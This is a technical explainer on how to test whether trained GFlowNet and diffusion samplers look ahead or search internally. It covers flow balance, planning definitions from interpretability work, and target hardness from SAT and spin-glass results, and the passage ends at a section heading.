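# How to test whether a trained amortized sampler looks ahead or searches internally

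## What amortized samplers do and why their inner workings are in question

An amortized sampler is a neural network that draws samples from a probability distribution too large or too irregular to sample directly. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once. The trained network then produces each new sample with little computation and without a fresh search or simulation, so the computation used in training is spread over all later uses (hence "amortized"). Researchers use these samplers to propose molecules, fit statistical models and generate text under constraints. The two main kinds are GFlowNets (generative flow networks), which assemble a discrete object piece by piece, and diffusion samplers, which move a random point through many small noisy steps until it follows the desired distribution.

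Both kinds build a sample in steps, and in both, a good early step depends on what later steps can reach. While computing a step, the trained network might represent some of the possible futures and compare them. Or it might have learned the right probabilities for each step without representing any particular future, and the samples could look the same either way. The difference matters for understanding these networks and for plans such as Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic AI system that would rely on such samplers.

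### A score that nobody can add up

The problem begins with a score. For any finished object $x$, whether a molecule, a string or a sentence, a function $R(x)$, the reward, returns a non-negative number. The task is to draw objects with probability proportional to that number:

$$p(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x').$$

The distribution $p$ is the target distribution. Computing $R$ for one object is usually easy, but computing $Z$ is usually infeasible because the sum runs over every possible object. As Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) note in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, the space of objects is exponentially large. For strings of 100 binary digits, the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms.

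Building the object in steps doesn't get around the missing $Z$, because the correct probabilities at each step contain sums of the same kind. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of filling the gap between a sentence about a hungry cat and a sentence saying that the cat is now sleepy and no longer hungry. A language model can score any candidate, and one about eating a mouse scores well. But picking the first word with the correct probability requires adding up the scores of all the fillers that begin with that word.

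The traditional way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some object, makes many small random changes and uses the reward to decide which to keep. It works poorly when the target has many high-reward regions (modes) separated by low-reward ones, because small changes rarely move the chain from one mode to another. Ordinary reinforcement learning also falls short, because it maximizes reward and so tends to settle on one or a few modes, whereas a sampler should visit every mode in proportion to its reward.

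### How a GFlowNet builds an object

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the GFlowNet in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. A state $s$ is a partly built object, starting with the empty object $s_0$, and each action adds a piece. The states and actions form the nodes and arrows of a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from less complete objects to more complete ones and no path returns to an earlier state. A trajectory is a full path from $s_0$ to a finished object. A neural network computes the forward policy $P_F(s'\mid s)$, the probability of each possible next state $s'$ given the current state $s$. To sample an object, one feeds the current state to the network, draws an action from the resulting probabilities, and repeats until the object is complete.

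Suppose a policy writes strings of ten binary digits from left to right. The all-zeros string has reward 30, the all-ones string has reward 10, and each of the other 1,022 strings has reward 0.01. This target has two modes, which differ in every digit. To sample from it correctly, the policy has to get right how often the first digit is 0.

GFlowNets get their name from picturing probability as water flowing through a network of pipes. An amount $Z$ enters at the empty string, divides at each state, and delivers exactly $R(x)$ to each finished string $x$. Flow conservation means that whatever enters an intermediate state also leaves it. The flow $F(s)$ is the total passing through $s$. Because each string here can be built in only one way, $F(s)$ equals the summed reward of the completions of $s$, the finished strings still reachable from it. The correct probability of a step is the flow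 into the next state divided by the flow through the current one.

| Partial string | Completions | Flow | Correct probability of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1,024 | 50.22 | – |
| 0 | 512 | 35.11 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 512 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| 00 | 256 | 32.55 | 0.93 |
| 01 | 256 | 2.56 | 0.07 |

The first digit should be 0 about 70 per cent of the time. $R$ scores only finished strings, so this 0.70 comes entirely from rewards that appear nine steps later. If the reward of the all-ones string rose from 10 to 30, the correct probability of starting with 0 would fall to 0.50, although the sampler would still start from the same empty string. Later steps cannot repair a bad start, because the all-ones string is out of reach once the first digit is 0.

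Most objects, unlike these strings, can be built in many orders. Adding up the rewards of all continuations then counts a molecule, for example, once for each order in which a chemist can assemble it. Bengio and colleagues prove that a policy built on such sums draws $x$ with probability proportional to $n(x)R(x)$, where $n(x)$ is the number of routes to $x$. Large molecules have far more routes, so they would dominate the samples. A backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$, which gives the probability of each way to remove one piece from $s'$, corrects this by dividing each object's reward among the routes that lead to it. In general, then, $F(s)$ sums the rewards of the completions, each weighted by the probability that a backward walk from that completion passes through $s$. A designer can fix the backward policy in advance, for instance by giving every removable piece equal probability, or train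 it along with the forward policy. The backward policy is used only in training and has no direct role in generating objects.

### Trajectory balance

Nobody can compute these flows exactly on a problem of realistic size, so the network has to learn policies consistent with them. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed what has become a standard training objective. For a trajectory $\tau$ that runs through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and ends at the object $x=s_n$, the loss compares two flows:

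$$F_{\text{policy}}(\tau)=Z_\theta\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}P_F(s_{i+1}\mid s_i),\qquad F_{\text{target}}(\tau)=R(x)\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}P_B(s_i\mid s_{i+1}).$$

It is the squared difference between their logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TB}}(\tau)=\bigl(\log F_{\text{policy}}(\tau)-\log F_{\text{target}}(\tau)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, and $Z_\theta$ is one of them, a running estimate of the unknown total $Z$. The first flow, $F_{\text{policy}}$, is what the current forward policy sends down this trajectory. The target flow, $F_{\text{target}}$, is the reward $R(x)$ times the share that the backward policy assigns to this trajectory. The loss is zero when the two flows are equal and grows as they become more different. Each training step draws a trajectory, computes the loss, and changes $\theta$ slightly to reduce it.

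In the string example, every string has a single route, so all the backward probabilities equal 1. With the correct policy, $F_{\text{policy}}$ for the all-zeros string is $50.22\times\frac{35.11}{50.22}\times\frac{32.55}{35.11}\times\dots\times\frac{30}{30.01}$. The flows cancel, leaving the reward, 30. Whitammer and colleagues prove that, in general, if the loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the forward policy samples exactly in proportion to $R$.

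Requiring the loss to be zero on *every* trajectory is demanding. Suppose that training never includes the all-ones string and that the network treats it like any ordinary string. With $Z_\theta=40.23$, the loss can then be zero on all the other 1,023 strings, while the all-ones string turns up once in about 4,000 samples instead of once in five. More generally, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the sampling error by the square root of the average loss times a coverage factor, which becomes infinite if training omits trajectories on which the forward and backward flows disagree. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowState*, describe a similar failure on a grid with high-reward modes near its corners, where the sampler finds one corner and stops visiting the other three. To lower the risk, Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues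 (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, mix some uniformly random steps into the training trajectories. A low training loss alone is therefore weak evidence that a sampler has taken distant modes into account.

The order of construction also matters. Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets*, trained samplers on strings in which the later symbols are noisy checksums of the earlier ones. When the sampler wrote the earlier symbols first, all ten training runs converged. When seven of those positions swapped places with seven checksum positions in the order, one run in ten converged within 100,000 iterations. The target was the same in both cases, but the network had to learn different step probabilities, so the difficulty of an early step depends on both the target and the order of construction.

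### Diffusion samplers

A diffusion sampler carries the same idea over to continuous space, where an object is a point $\mathbf{x}$ with many coordinates. In the setting that Sendera, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers*, time runs from 0 to 1 in small increments of length $h$. If $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the position after $k$ steps, the next position is

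$$\mathbf{x}_{k+1}=\mathbf{x}_k+h\,u_\theta(\mathbf{x}_k,kh)+\sigma\sqrt{h}\;\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_k .$$

The term $u_\theta$ is the drift, a push whose direction and size the network computes from the current position and the time $kh$. The vector $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Image generators use similar machinery but learn from large collections of example pictures, whereas a diffusion sampler has only the unnormalized density $R(\mathbf{x})$ and sometimes its gradient. Training therefore has to simulate trajectories, evaluate $R$ where they end, and adjust the drift accordingly. Trajectory balance applies with little change: a state is a position together with a time, an action is a jump to the next position, and the forward policy is the Gaussian distribution of possible jumps. Two distant modes pose the familiar difficulty,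 because a point that starts between them must end at each with the right frequency. The best early push therefore depends on both modes, and an exact formula for it exists. Sendera and colleagues single out credit assignment, getting the signal from the final density back to the early steps, as one of the things training methods need to improve.

### One pass for each step

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input is a list of numbers that goes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using learned weights and passes the results to the next layer. Activations are the intermediate values the layers produce. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. If the network represents a future step while choosing the present one, that representation must be in the activations.

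*Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes neural samplers as needing only one forward pass to generate a sample. Samplers that work step by step normally need one pass per step, so the ten-digit string takes ten passes. In the simplest design, described in a GFlowNet tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022), the same network runs at every step and takes as input the state that its last action produced. Only the partial object carries over from one pass to the next. If the first pass did work out a route to the all-ones string, its activations are gone by the second pass, which would have to work out the route again from the digit "1". (A transformer that writes text from left to right is a partial exception, since activations at earlier positions remain available to later ones.) This narrows the search for lookahead to the inside of a single pass, at one step.

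### What remains unknown

A sampler for a single fixed target as small as the ten-digit strings doesn't need lookahead, because training can store the 0.70 in the weights. Storage is a less plausible explanation when one network has to handle many targets. Gritsaev and colleagues include Sudoku among their problems, and each puzzle defines its own target. A digit placed early is a good choice only if the remaining cells can still be filled validly, and a puzzle absent from training has no stored answer. But the network might have learned a smooth general rule that picks good digits without lookahead, so successful sampling would not show which mechanism it uses.

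Bengio and colleagues describe training a GFlowNet as amortizing the computation that search requires, and Whitammer and colleagues say this computation is done through learning, "not through search at generation time". Both statements describe the procedure around the network, in which nobody runs a tree search or a long Markov chain to draw each sample. They leave open whether the network searches internally. Training pushes it towards outputs that an exhaustive search would have given, and a compressed form of search is one conceivable way of producing them.

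Game-playing networks show that a trained network can look ahead internally. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes work by Jenner and colleagues, who found that the chess network of Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one side). *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends that analysis to longer horizons and alternative moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the internal plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares, and whose activations encode upcoming box moves. These results apply only partly to samplers. A chess network can do well by following one excellent line of play, but a sampler needs the total weight of all the completions that could follow each step,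 and a few completions may be a poor guide to that total.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a trained GFlowNet or diffusion sampler for internal lookahead or search. The only interpretability study of a GFlowNet's activations found so far, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) by A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, looked for chemical properties and did not test for lookahead. Holeczek and colleagues report finding little work aimed at understanding GFlowNets, and the tool they built displays trajectories and step probabilities but not activations.

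## Deciding what would count as lookahead or search

The correct step probabilities depend on future rewards, so any accurate sampler's outputs will correlate with those rewards, whether or not it looks ahead internally. A test must therefore distinguish a network that represents particular futures from one that produces the right probabilities without doing so. This requires defining lookahead and search precisely enough that an experiment could show a network does neither.

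### Why the correct policy depends on the future

Take a single arrow of the graph, from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$. The flow along it equals the flow through $s$ times the share that the forward policy sends on to $s'$. It also equals the flow through $s'$ times the share that the backward policy traces back to $s$:

$$F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)=F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s').$$

Researchers call this condition detailed balance. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) proves that if it holds on every arrow, the flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out of it. Dividing by $F(s)$ gives the correct policy:

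$$P_F(s'\mid s)=\frac{F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')}{F(s)}.$$

The forward probabilities from $s$ add up to 1, so the flows also obey a recursion:

$$F(s)=\sum_{s'}P_B(s\mid s')\,F(s'),\qquad F(x)=R(x)\ \text{for a finished object } x.$$

*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turns this recursion into an algorithm called flow iteration. The algorithm starts from the rewards of the finished objects and repeatedly updates the value of each earlier state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing. When each object has only one construction path, every backward probability equals 1, and the policy reduces to the ratio $F(s')/F(s)$ that gave the step probabilities for the ten-digit strings.

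Every reward in that ratio is in the future, even when the sampler is only a table with one stored number per step, which nobody would say looks ahead.

Two complications arise outside this simple case. When objects have several construction paths, the correct probabilities depend on the backward policy as well as the target. Hu and colleagues point out that propagating the rewards backward under any positive backward policy gives a valid set of flows with its own forward policy, so two perfect samplers for the same target can disagree about the first step. Also, *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) allows any probabilities at states with zero flow, because the sampler never visits them, so odd behaviour at such a state is not evidence about planning. Strings written from left to right, with positive rewards throughout, avoid both problems.

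### Three targets for three-bit strings

Three targets, A, B and C, assign rewards to the eight strings of three binary digits. All three give a reward of 2 to every string that starts with 0, but they differ in the rewards they give to strings that start with 1.

| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R(100)$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $R(101)$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $R(110)$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $R(111)$ | 21 | 6 | 5 |
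| $F(0)$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| $F(1)$ | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| $F(10)$ | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| $F(11)$ | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Probability that the first digit is 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a second 1 after a first 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Targets A and C differ in a single reward, which the sampler can collect only by adding two more digits after the first. This difference lowers the probability of starting with 1 from 24/32 in A to 8/16 in C. Target B rearranges the rewards among sequences with the same first digit, which doesn't change the first-step probabilities.

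A sampler can get the probabilities wrong if it scores each first digit by its best completion, as a game player would, instead of by the total over all completions. Under target A, it would compare 21 with 2 and choose 1 as the first digit in 91 per cent of samples, which is far too often. Under target C, it would compare 5 with 2 and do so in 71 per cent of samples instead of 50. Under target B, it would get the correct 75 per cent, but only because all strings with the same first digit are worth the same.

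He and colleagues show that the total can also be calculated from an average. On a graph where each object has one path, the flow through a state is a rescaled version of the average reward that a completely random policy would get from there. If one finishes the string by flipping coins under target A, the average reward is 6 after a first 1 and 2 after a first 0. Each first digit has four completions, so multiplying by four gives the flows of 24 and 8. The relation needs further conditions on graphs with several paths to an object. In reinforcement learning, this calculation is called policy evaluation, or the prediction problem, because it predicts the reward of a fixed policy without looking for a better one. He and colleagues used it to build samplers that performed competitively with standard GFlowNets.

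This makes it somewhat more plausible that a good sampler works without lookahead or search. A network can learn to predict an average by regression on many examples, as a network that predicts house prices does, and this training doesn't require it to represent the individual cases behind the average.

### One function, many mechanisms

The same recursion appears in reinforcement learning in logarithmic form. Write $V(s)=\log F(s)$. Then

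$$V(s)=\log\sum_{s'}\exp\bigl(\log P_B(s\mid s')+V(s')\bigr).$$

This is a soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation gives each state the value of its best next action. The soft version replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so every action contributes and good ones contribute more. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) established the correspondence with agents that maximize reward plus entropy, a measure of how random their choices are. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) spells out the rewards: the agent receives $\log P_B(s\mid s')$ for each intermediate step and also receives $\log R(x)$ for the last step. Under target A, $V(1)$ is about 3.18 and $V(0)$ about 2.08. The difference of 1.10 corresponds to odds of three to one, which gives the same probability of 0.75 as before.

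Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive a similar equation for language models and take it further. An autoregressive model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. An energy-based model scores whole sequences and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing by a sum over all sequences, much as a GFlowNet's target does. Let $r(s,a)$ be the part of the whole-sequence score that comes from adding token $a$ to text $s$, and let $q(s,a)$ be the autoregressive model's score for that token. The two models define the same distribution when

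$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_q(s\oplus a),\qquad V_q(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp q(s,a),$$

where $s\oplus a$ is the text with the token added and the $V_q$ term drops out at the end of the sequence. Blondel and colleagues prove that this mapping is one to one: each $r$ has exactly one matching $q$, and the reverse. They conclude that an autoregressive model "inherently has the ability to look ahead", provided that it learns $q$ well.

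"Look ahead" in that sentence describes a function. The right $q$ includes the value of everything that could follow, however a network computes it. For the first digit under target A, one program could return a stored 0.75, another could add up all eight rewards and divide, and a third could add $F(10)$ and $F(11)$ and compare the sum with $F(0)$. All three produce the same output, so comparing them as functions cannot tell them apart.

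Blondel and colleagues calculate that converting $q$ into $r$ takes a number of operations proportional to the length of the sequence, whereas explicitly converting $r$ into $q$ takes a number that grows exponentially with it. Training avoids this exponential computation by fitting $q$ directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the distributions defined by $r$ and the fitted $q$ is at most $2T$ times the largest error in $q$, where $T$ is the maximum sequence length. With $T=10$ and no error above 0.01, the divergence cannot exceed 0.2. Blondel and colleagues also show that some transformer can approximate $q$ to any desired accuracy, although its width has to grow with the vocabulary.

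These results answer Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 argument that training on the next token is structurally short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible solution to that training problem already takes the whole future into account, so failures must come from the difficulty of reaching it. This leaves open whether training does reach that solution and what the network computes if it does. Their experiments compare the losses and output scores of very small models but don't examine activations. They name as a limitation that $q$ has to "implicitly compute" the value of all possible futures from the past alone. How a trained network does this is also the open question about samplers.

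### Three rival hypotheses

Suppose a conditional sampler, which takes a description of the target as input, gives the correct first step for targets A, B and C. Three different explanations of what happens in its forward pass could all fit these outputs.

The network may be using a learned flow estimate, in which case it turns the description and the current state directly into step probabilities. It may form intermediate quantities, perhaps something close to $F(1)$ or the odds of a 1, but nothing in its activations represents 10, 11 or 111. As with the Sudoku puzzles, success on new targets doesn't rule this out.

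In internal lookahead, some activation represents a particular future step or completion, and the choice of the present step depends on that activation. Representing one such future is enough. For example, under target A, a network could detect that 111 has an unusually high reward, treat the other strings as a constant background, and raise the probability of a first 1 to nearly 0.75.

Internal search requires the network to generate several candidate futures, assign a value to each, and then combine or compare the values. For example, it could assign 2 to the continuation 10 and 22 to the continuation 11, add these values to get 24, and compare the sum with 8.

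Search is thus a special case of lookahead, and real networks may mix mechanisms. A chess program searches a few moves deep and then applies a learned evaluation to the positions it reaches. A sampler could likewise represent the next two digits explicitly and rely on learned estimates of the flow beyond them. The mechanism could also change as the object grows. It is easy to compare the two completions that remain after 11, but a 100-digit string has about $10^{30}$ possible completions at the start. It therefore makes more sense to ask how the network computes a particular step than whether it searches in general.

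The learned flow estimate should be the default account, because it assumes the least and the training loss depends only on outputs. Evidence for the other two accounts has to be something a direct fit would be unlikely to produce.

The input format can invalidate the comparison. If the description lists all eight rewards, the first layer already has the information that 111 is worth 21, and a single layer can add the four relevant numbers. Calling that lookahead would make the term meaningless. The three-bit example helps fix definitions, but an informative experiment needs a description from which the network must work out what the completions are worth.

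### What published definitions require

Researchers who study planning in other networks have had to make similar distinctions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Bush and colleagues relate this definition to classical AI, which treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and to reinforcement learning, which usually requires the agent to consult an explicit model of its environment. They relax the latter requirement because their agent has no separate model, so it only has to predict consequences somehow.

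They also distinguish decision-time planning, which happens while the agent chooses an action, from background planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment during training to improve its policy. Their definition covers only decision-time planning. The same distinction applies to amortized samplers. Training passes information about final rewards back to early steps, and flow iteration does so explicitly, by summing over futures. A network trained on the results could choose every step well without planning at decision time.

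In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning in language models. A representation of a future word or concept must cause the model to produce it at a position beyond the next token (forward planning), and must also cause the model to produce a context that suits it (backward planning). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation probably did not affect that word. An earlier workshop version, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, stated the definition for a single pass, which is also where lookahead in a simple sampler would have to occur.

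Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence because a model's future output can be predictable without planning. A probe could easily predict what a model will write if it always repeats the same token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and neither task needs planning. Probes can also recover information that a network never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "planning-compatible representations" when a probe can detect information about the future, and "causally active planning sites" when activation patching shows that the output depends on that information. At the line break, most of the language models it examined on rhyming met the first standard but not the second.

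*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues, gives a third definition, which is the most explicit about tests. It starts from a feature, meaning a direction in the activations, that promotes a specific future token. The model counts as planning only if subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the model writes the future token, this counts as improvisation. A case falls under "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense. A sampler whose input spells out the best string would fall in this category.

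### What fails when the future is random

All these definitions assume that the model's future behavior is more or less fixed. The trained Sokoban agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so it makes sense to ask which route it will follow. Nainani and colleagues compare one generated text with another and check whether a word has disappeared.

A sampler has no such route, because its forward pass outputs a set of probabilities and a random-number generator outside the network picks the digit. Under target A, a perfect sampler writes 111 in 66 per cent of samples. Under target B, it writes each of the four strings that start with 1 in 19 per cent. Even a network that computed every completion at the first step could not represent which string it was about to write, because the random draws that determine the string have not yet happened.

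A sampler may therefore be looking ahead even if the planned item still appears in its output after an intervention. Suppose the network represents the high value of 111 at the first step, and an experimenter alters this representation in the first pass only, so that 111 appears to be worth 1. The probability of a first 1 falls from 24/32 to 4/12. The later passes are intact, so when a 1 comes first, the sampler goes on to 111 as often as before. The string still appears in 29 per cent of samples, and an experimenter who looked at only a few outputs could conclude that the intervention had done nothing. The right measurement is the change in probabilities, which the network outputs directly at every step.

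Forward planning also loses its separate meaning in the simplest samplers, where only the partial object passes from one step to the next. A language model can store a rhyme word at the end of one line and use it again at the end of the next. In these samplers, a representation of 111 in the first pass can affect the rest of the string only through the first digit, so it can help cause the future item only by shaping what comes before it. Of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, then, the one to keep is backward planning, which requires the representation of a later possibility to shape the present step.

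Bush and colleagues' requirement that plans influence action applies to a sampler unchanged. Their requirement that the agent form plans also applies, if a plan can be a possible continuation with a weight and no commitment to carry it out. The requirement that it evaluate plans needs adapting. In Sokoban, an agent that drops a poor route in favour of a better one gives evidence that it evaluates routes. For a sampler, dropping poor continuations would be a mistake, because under target A the string 100 should still turn up once in 32 samples. A sampler evaluates well if it gives each continuation the right weight, including the poor ones.

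With these changes, the working definition of looking ahead at a state has three conditions. An activation in that pass must carry information about a particular future step or completion. The network must have had to compute this information, because it could not simply copy it from the input. Changing the information must also shift the current step's probabilities in the direction given by the flow formula, and by roughly the same amount. The sampler searches if at least two pieces of information meet these conditions, each about a different future, and the output depends on their combination.

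Targets A and B let us derive numerical predictions from this definition. Suppose that during the first step under target A, a network holds separate values of 2 and 22 for the continuations 10 and 11. Replacing only the 22 with target B's 12 should lower the probability of a first 1 from 0.75 to 14/22, or 0.64. Replacing only the 2 with 12 should raise it to 34/42, or 0.81. Replacing both should leave it at 0.75. A network that carries only the total of 24 has no pair of activations that would produce these results.

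### Whether adding up futures is search

Some readers might still think that a network that passed that test was doing arithmetic rather than searching, because it added two numbers and "search" suggests exploring some options and discarding others. The network would be using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving the smaller problems inside it and reusing the answers.

The word "search" can be used very broadly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes inference as "searching for compatible configurations, either through optimization or sampling". That usage is reasonable in a tutorial meant to unify many methods, but it would leave nothing to test here, because every sampler would search by definition, even one that reads its probabilities from a table.

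The argument for counting dynamic programming as search is that it differs little from ordinary search. Blondel and colleagues describe their mapping as dynamic programming on a directed acyclic graph. Taking the maximum at each state finds the single best path. Taking the soft maximum over the same graph instead gives the total that determines the sampling probabilities, which a sampler's task requires. It would be strange to call the calculation search when it keeps the largest value but not when it keeps the sum.

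The argument against counting summation as search is that it doesn't involve choosing what to explore. A chess program selects which lines to examine more deeply, and much of the interest in finding search inside a network comes from that ability to direct computation. Dynamic programming, by contrast, visits every state in a fixed order. The policy evaluation described by He and colleagues seems even less like search, since it only predicts the reward from random behaviour.

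It is better to count a calculation over future states as search if it meets two conditions, and to report which kind of search it is. First, the calculation must happen in the forward pass that chooses the step, which excludes sums already built into the weights during training. Second, the network must compute separate values for future states before combining them, which excludes a single weighted sum of the inputs. A network that meets both conditions performs exhaustive search, or selective search if it also chooses which futures to expand. Evidence of exhaustive search is not evidence that the network can make that choice.

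No network can represent $10^{30}$ completions one by one, so to search exhaustively on a 100-digit string, it would have to merge states that have the same future. Some targets allow this. For example, if the reward depends only on how many 1s the string contains, all partial strings with the same length and the same number of 1s have equal flow, and about 5,000 values are enough. A network that computed those values in turn would be searching over groups of futures, while one that had learned a formula for the total would have a flow estimate. When the target has no such regularity, the network's computation has to be selective or approximate.

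Finding the right partial sums is not quite enough either. Under target A, the rewards of 100 and 101 add up to 2, and those of 110 and 111 add up to 22. These sums are the flows through 10 and 11, but grouping the same four strings by last digit also gives 2 and 22. A network that grouped them this way would hold the expected numbers without representing any state that the sampler could visit next. Swapping the rewards of 110 and 111, which are 1 and 21, distinguishes the two possibilities, because the sum for second digit 1 stays at 22 while the sum for last digit 1 drops to 2.

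## Choosing a target and training a sampler worth testing

Some targets need no lookahead. Suppose the reward of a string is a product of factors, one for each digit. Dividing the flow of the next state by the flow of the current one cancels the factors for all later digits, so each digit's probability depends only on that digit's factor. A sampler can match this target perfectly without looking ahead, so an experimenter will find no lookahead inside it. Other targets are so irregular that no network of practical size can get the step probabilities right by any method, and there is little point in studying the internals of a sampler that has failed. Results from complexity theory and statistical physics help locate the useful targets between these extremes.

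### Strings that are easy to score and hard to write

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) constructed a target whose strings are easy to score, but no model of reasonable size can compute its next-symbol probabilities. They start from Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking an assignment is quick, but finding one that works may take exponentially many attempts, and no known method avoids this for every formula.

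Each string in the target consists of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A correct string of length $n$ scores $(1/3)^{n+1}$, and every other string scores 0. Suppose a sampler has written the formula and must choose the first bit of the assignment. All satisfying assignments of one formula have the same length, so they have the same score. The correct probability of a 1 is therefore the share of the formula's satisfying assignments that begin with 1.

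Anyone who could compute that share could solve SAT. Take a formula $\varphi$ and add one variable at the front to make a new formula $\varphi'$. If the new variable is 0, exactly one setting of the others works, and if it is 1, the others must satisfy $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ has $k$ solutions, the sampler should set the new variable to 1 with probability $k/(k+1)$. This is 0 if $\varphi$ has no solution and at least one half if it has any, so a sampler that got this probability right would determine in one step whether $\varphi$ has a solution.

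Lin and colleagues prove that, however much data and computation go into training, either the number of parameters or the time per step must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a widely believed conjecture which implies that no polynomial-size program can solve SAT, even with a stored hint for each input length. Under the same assumption, a model in which both quantities grow only polynomially cannot approximate the probabilities of some targets to within a constant factor. A model can avoid these limits by storing all the answers in exponentially many parameters and looking them up, or, given enough running time, by calling an explicit lookahead routine at every step.

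The theorem rules out both internal search and memorization in a forward pass of polynomial size, so a sampler's failure on such a target doesn't show how the sampler works.

However, the theorem does not set a maximum target size. It concerns the worst formulas and how difficulty grows with length, and Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether most easily scored languages are hard in this way. For 16-bit strings, a laptop can add up every completion. The theorem is a reason to prefer moderately hard targets over the hardest ones available, but determining which targets are moderately hard requires other evidence.

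### Where samplers break down in spin glasses

Physicists have studied typical random problems, as opposed to worst cases, in great detail. A spin is a variable that takes the value +1 or −1. In a spin glass, random couplings favour some combinations of spins over others, but they conflict, so no configuration satisfies them all. The probability of a configuration is proportional to $\exp(-E/T)$, where $E$ is its energy and $T$ is the temperature. At low temperatures, the probability concentrates in many separated low-energy regions, which makes the target rugged.

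In *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023) asked which of these distributions a neural sampler could handle even if its training went almost perfectly. They treated each kind of sampler as solving a sequence of inference problems. An autoregressive sampler that sets spins in random order has to infer the probabilities of the remaining spins from a known fraction of a correct sample. A diffusion sampler has to recover a correct sample from a noisy copy. In both cases the available information about the sample grows from none to complete, and the sampler has to infer accurately at every stage.

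When the inference problem has two competing solutions, an algorithm that starts with little information can settle on the wrong one and stay there, much as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point. No known efficient algorithm escapes the wrong solution, and Ghio and colleagues rely on a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can, including a trained network. Their calculations give the following limits for three problems in which Monte Carlo methods do better than neural samplers.

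| Problem | Monte Carlo works | Diffusion works | Autoregressive works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass of ±1 spins, three-way couplings | $T>0.682$ | $T>0.741$ | $T>0.759$ |
| The same with continuous spins | $T>0.612$ | $T>0.667$ | $T>0.707$ |
| Colouring random hypergraphs with two colours | fewer than 9.465 constraints per variable | fewer than about 8.4 | fewer than about 8.4 |

So at a temperature of 0.70, Monte Carlo can sample the first of these glasses efficiently, while both kinds of neural sampler should fail. Neural samplers have the advantage in some statistical inference problems, such as recovering a hidden vector whose entries are mostly zero from a noisy matrix. Diffusion and autoregressive samplers should work there once the scaled noise falls below about 0.981, whereas the literature predicts that Monte Carlo works only at lower noise. Failure by a neural sampler or a Monte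 Carlo chain therefore doesn't prove that a target is hard for every method.

According to the same analysis, the inference problem between the Monte Carlo limit and the neural limit is manageable before any spin is set and becomes hard only once some spins are set. An experimenter who examined only the first step of a sampler in this range could miss the steps where computing about the future matters most.

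These limits are exact only for infinitely many spins, and a system of 16 spins has no sharp transition. A practical approach is to train samplers over a range of temperatures, find the temperature where they begin to fail, and run the tests slightly above it.

### One target or many

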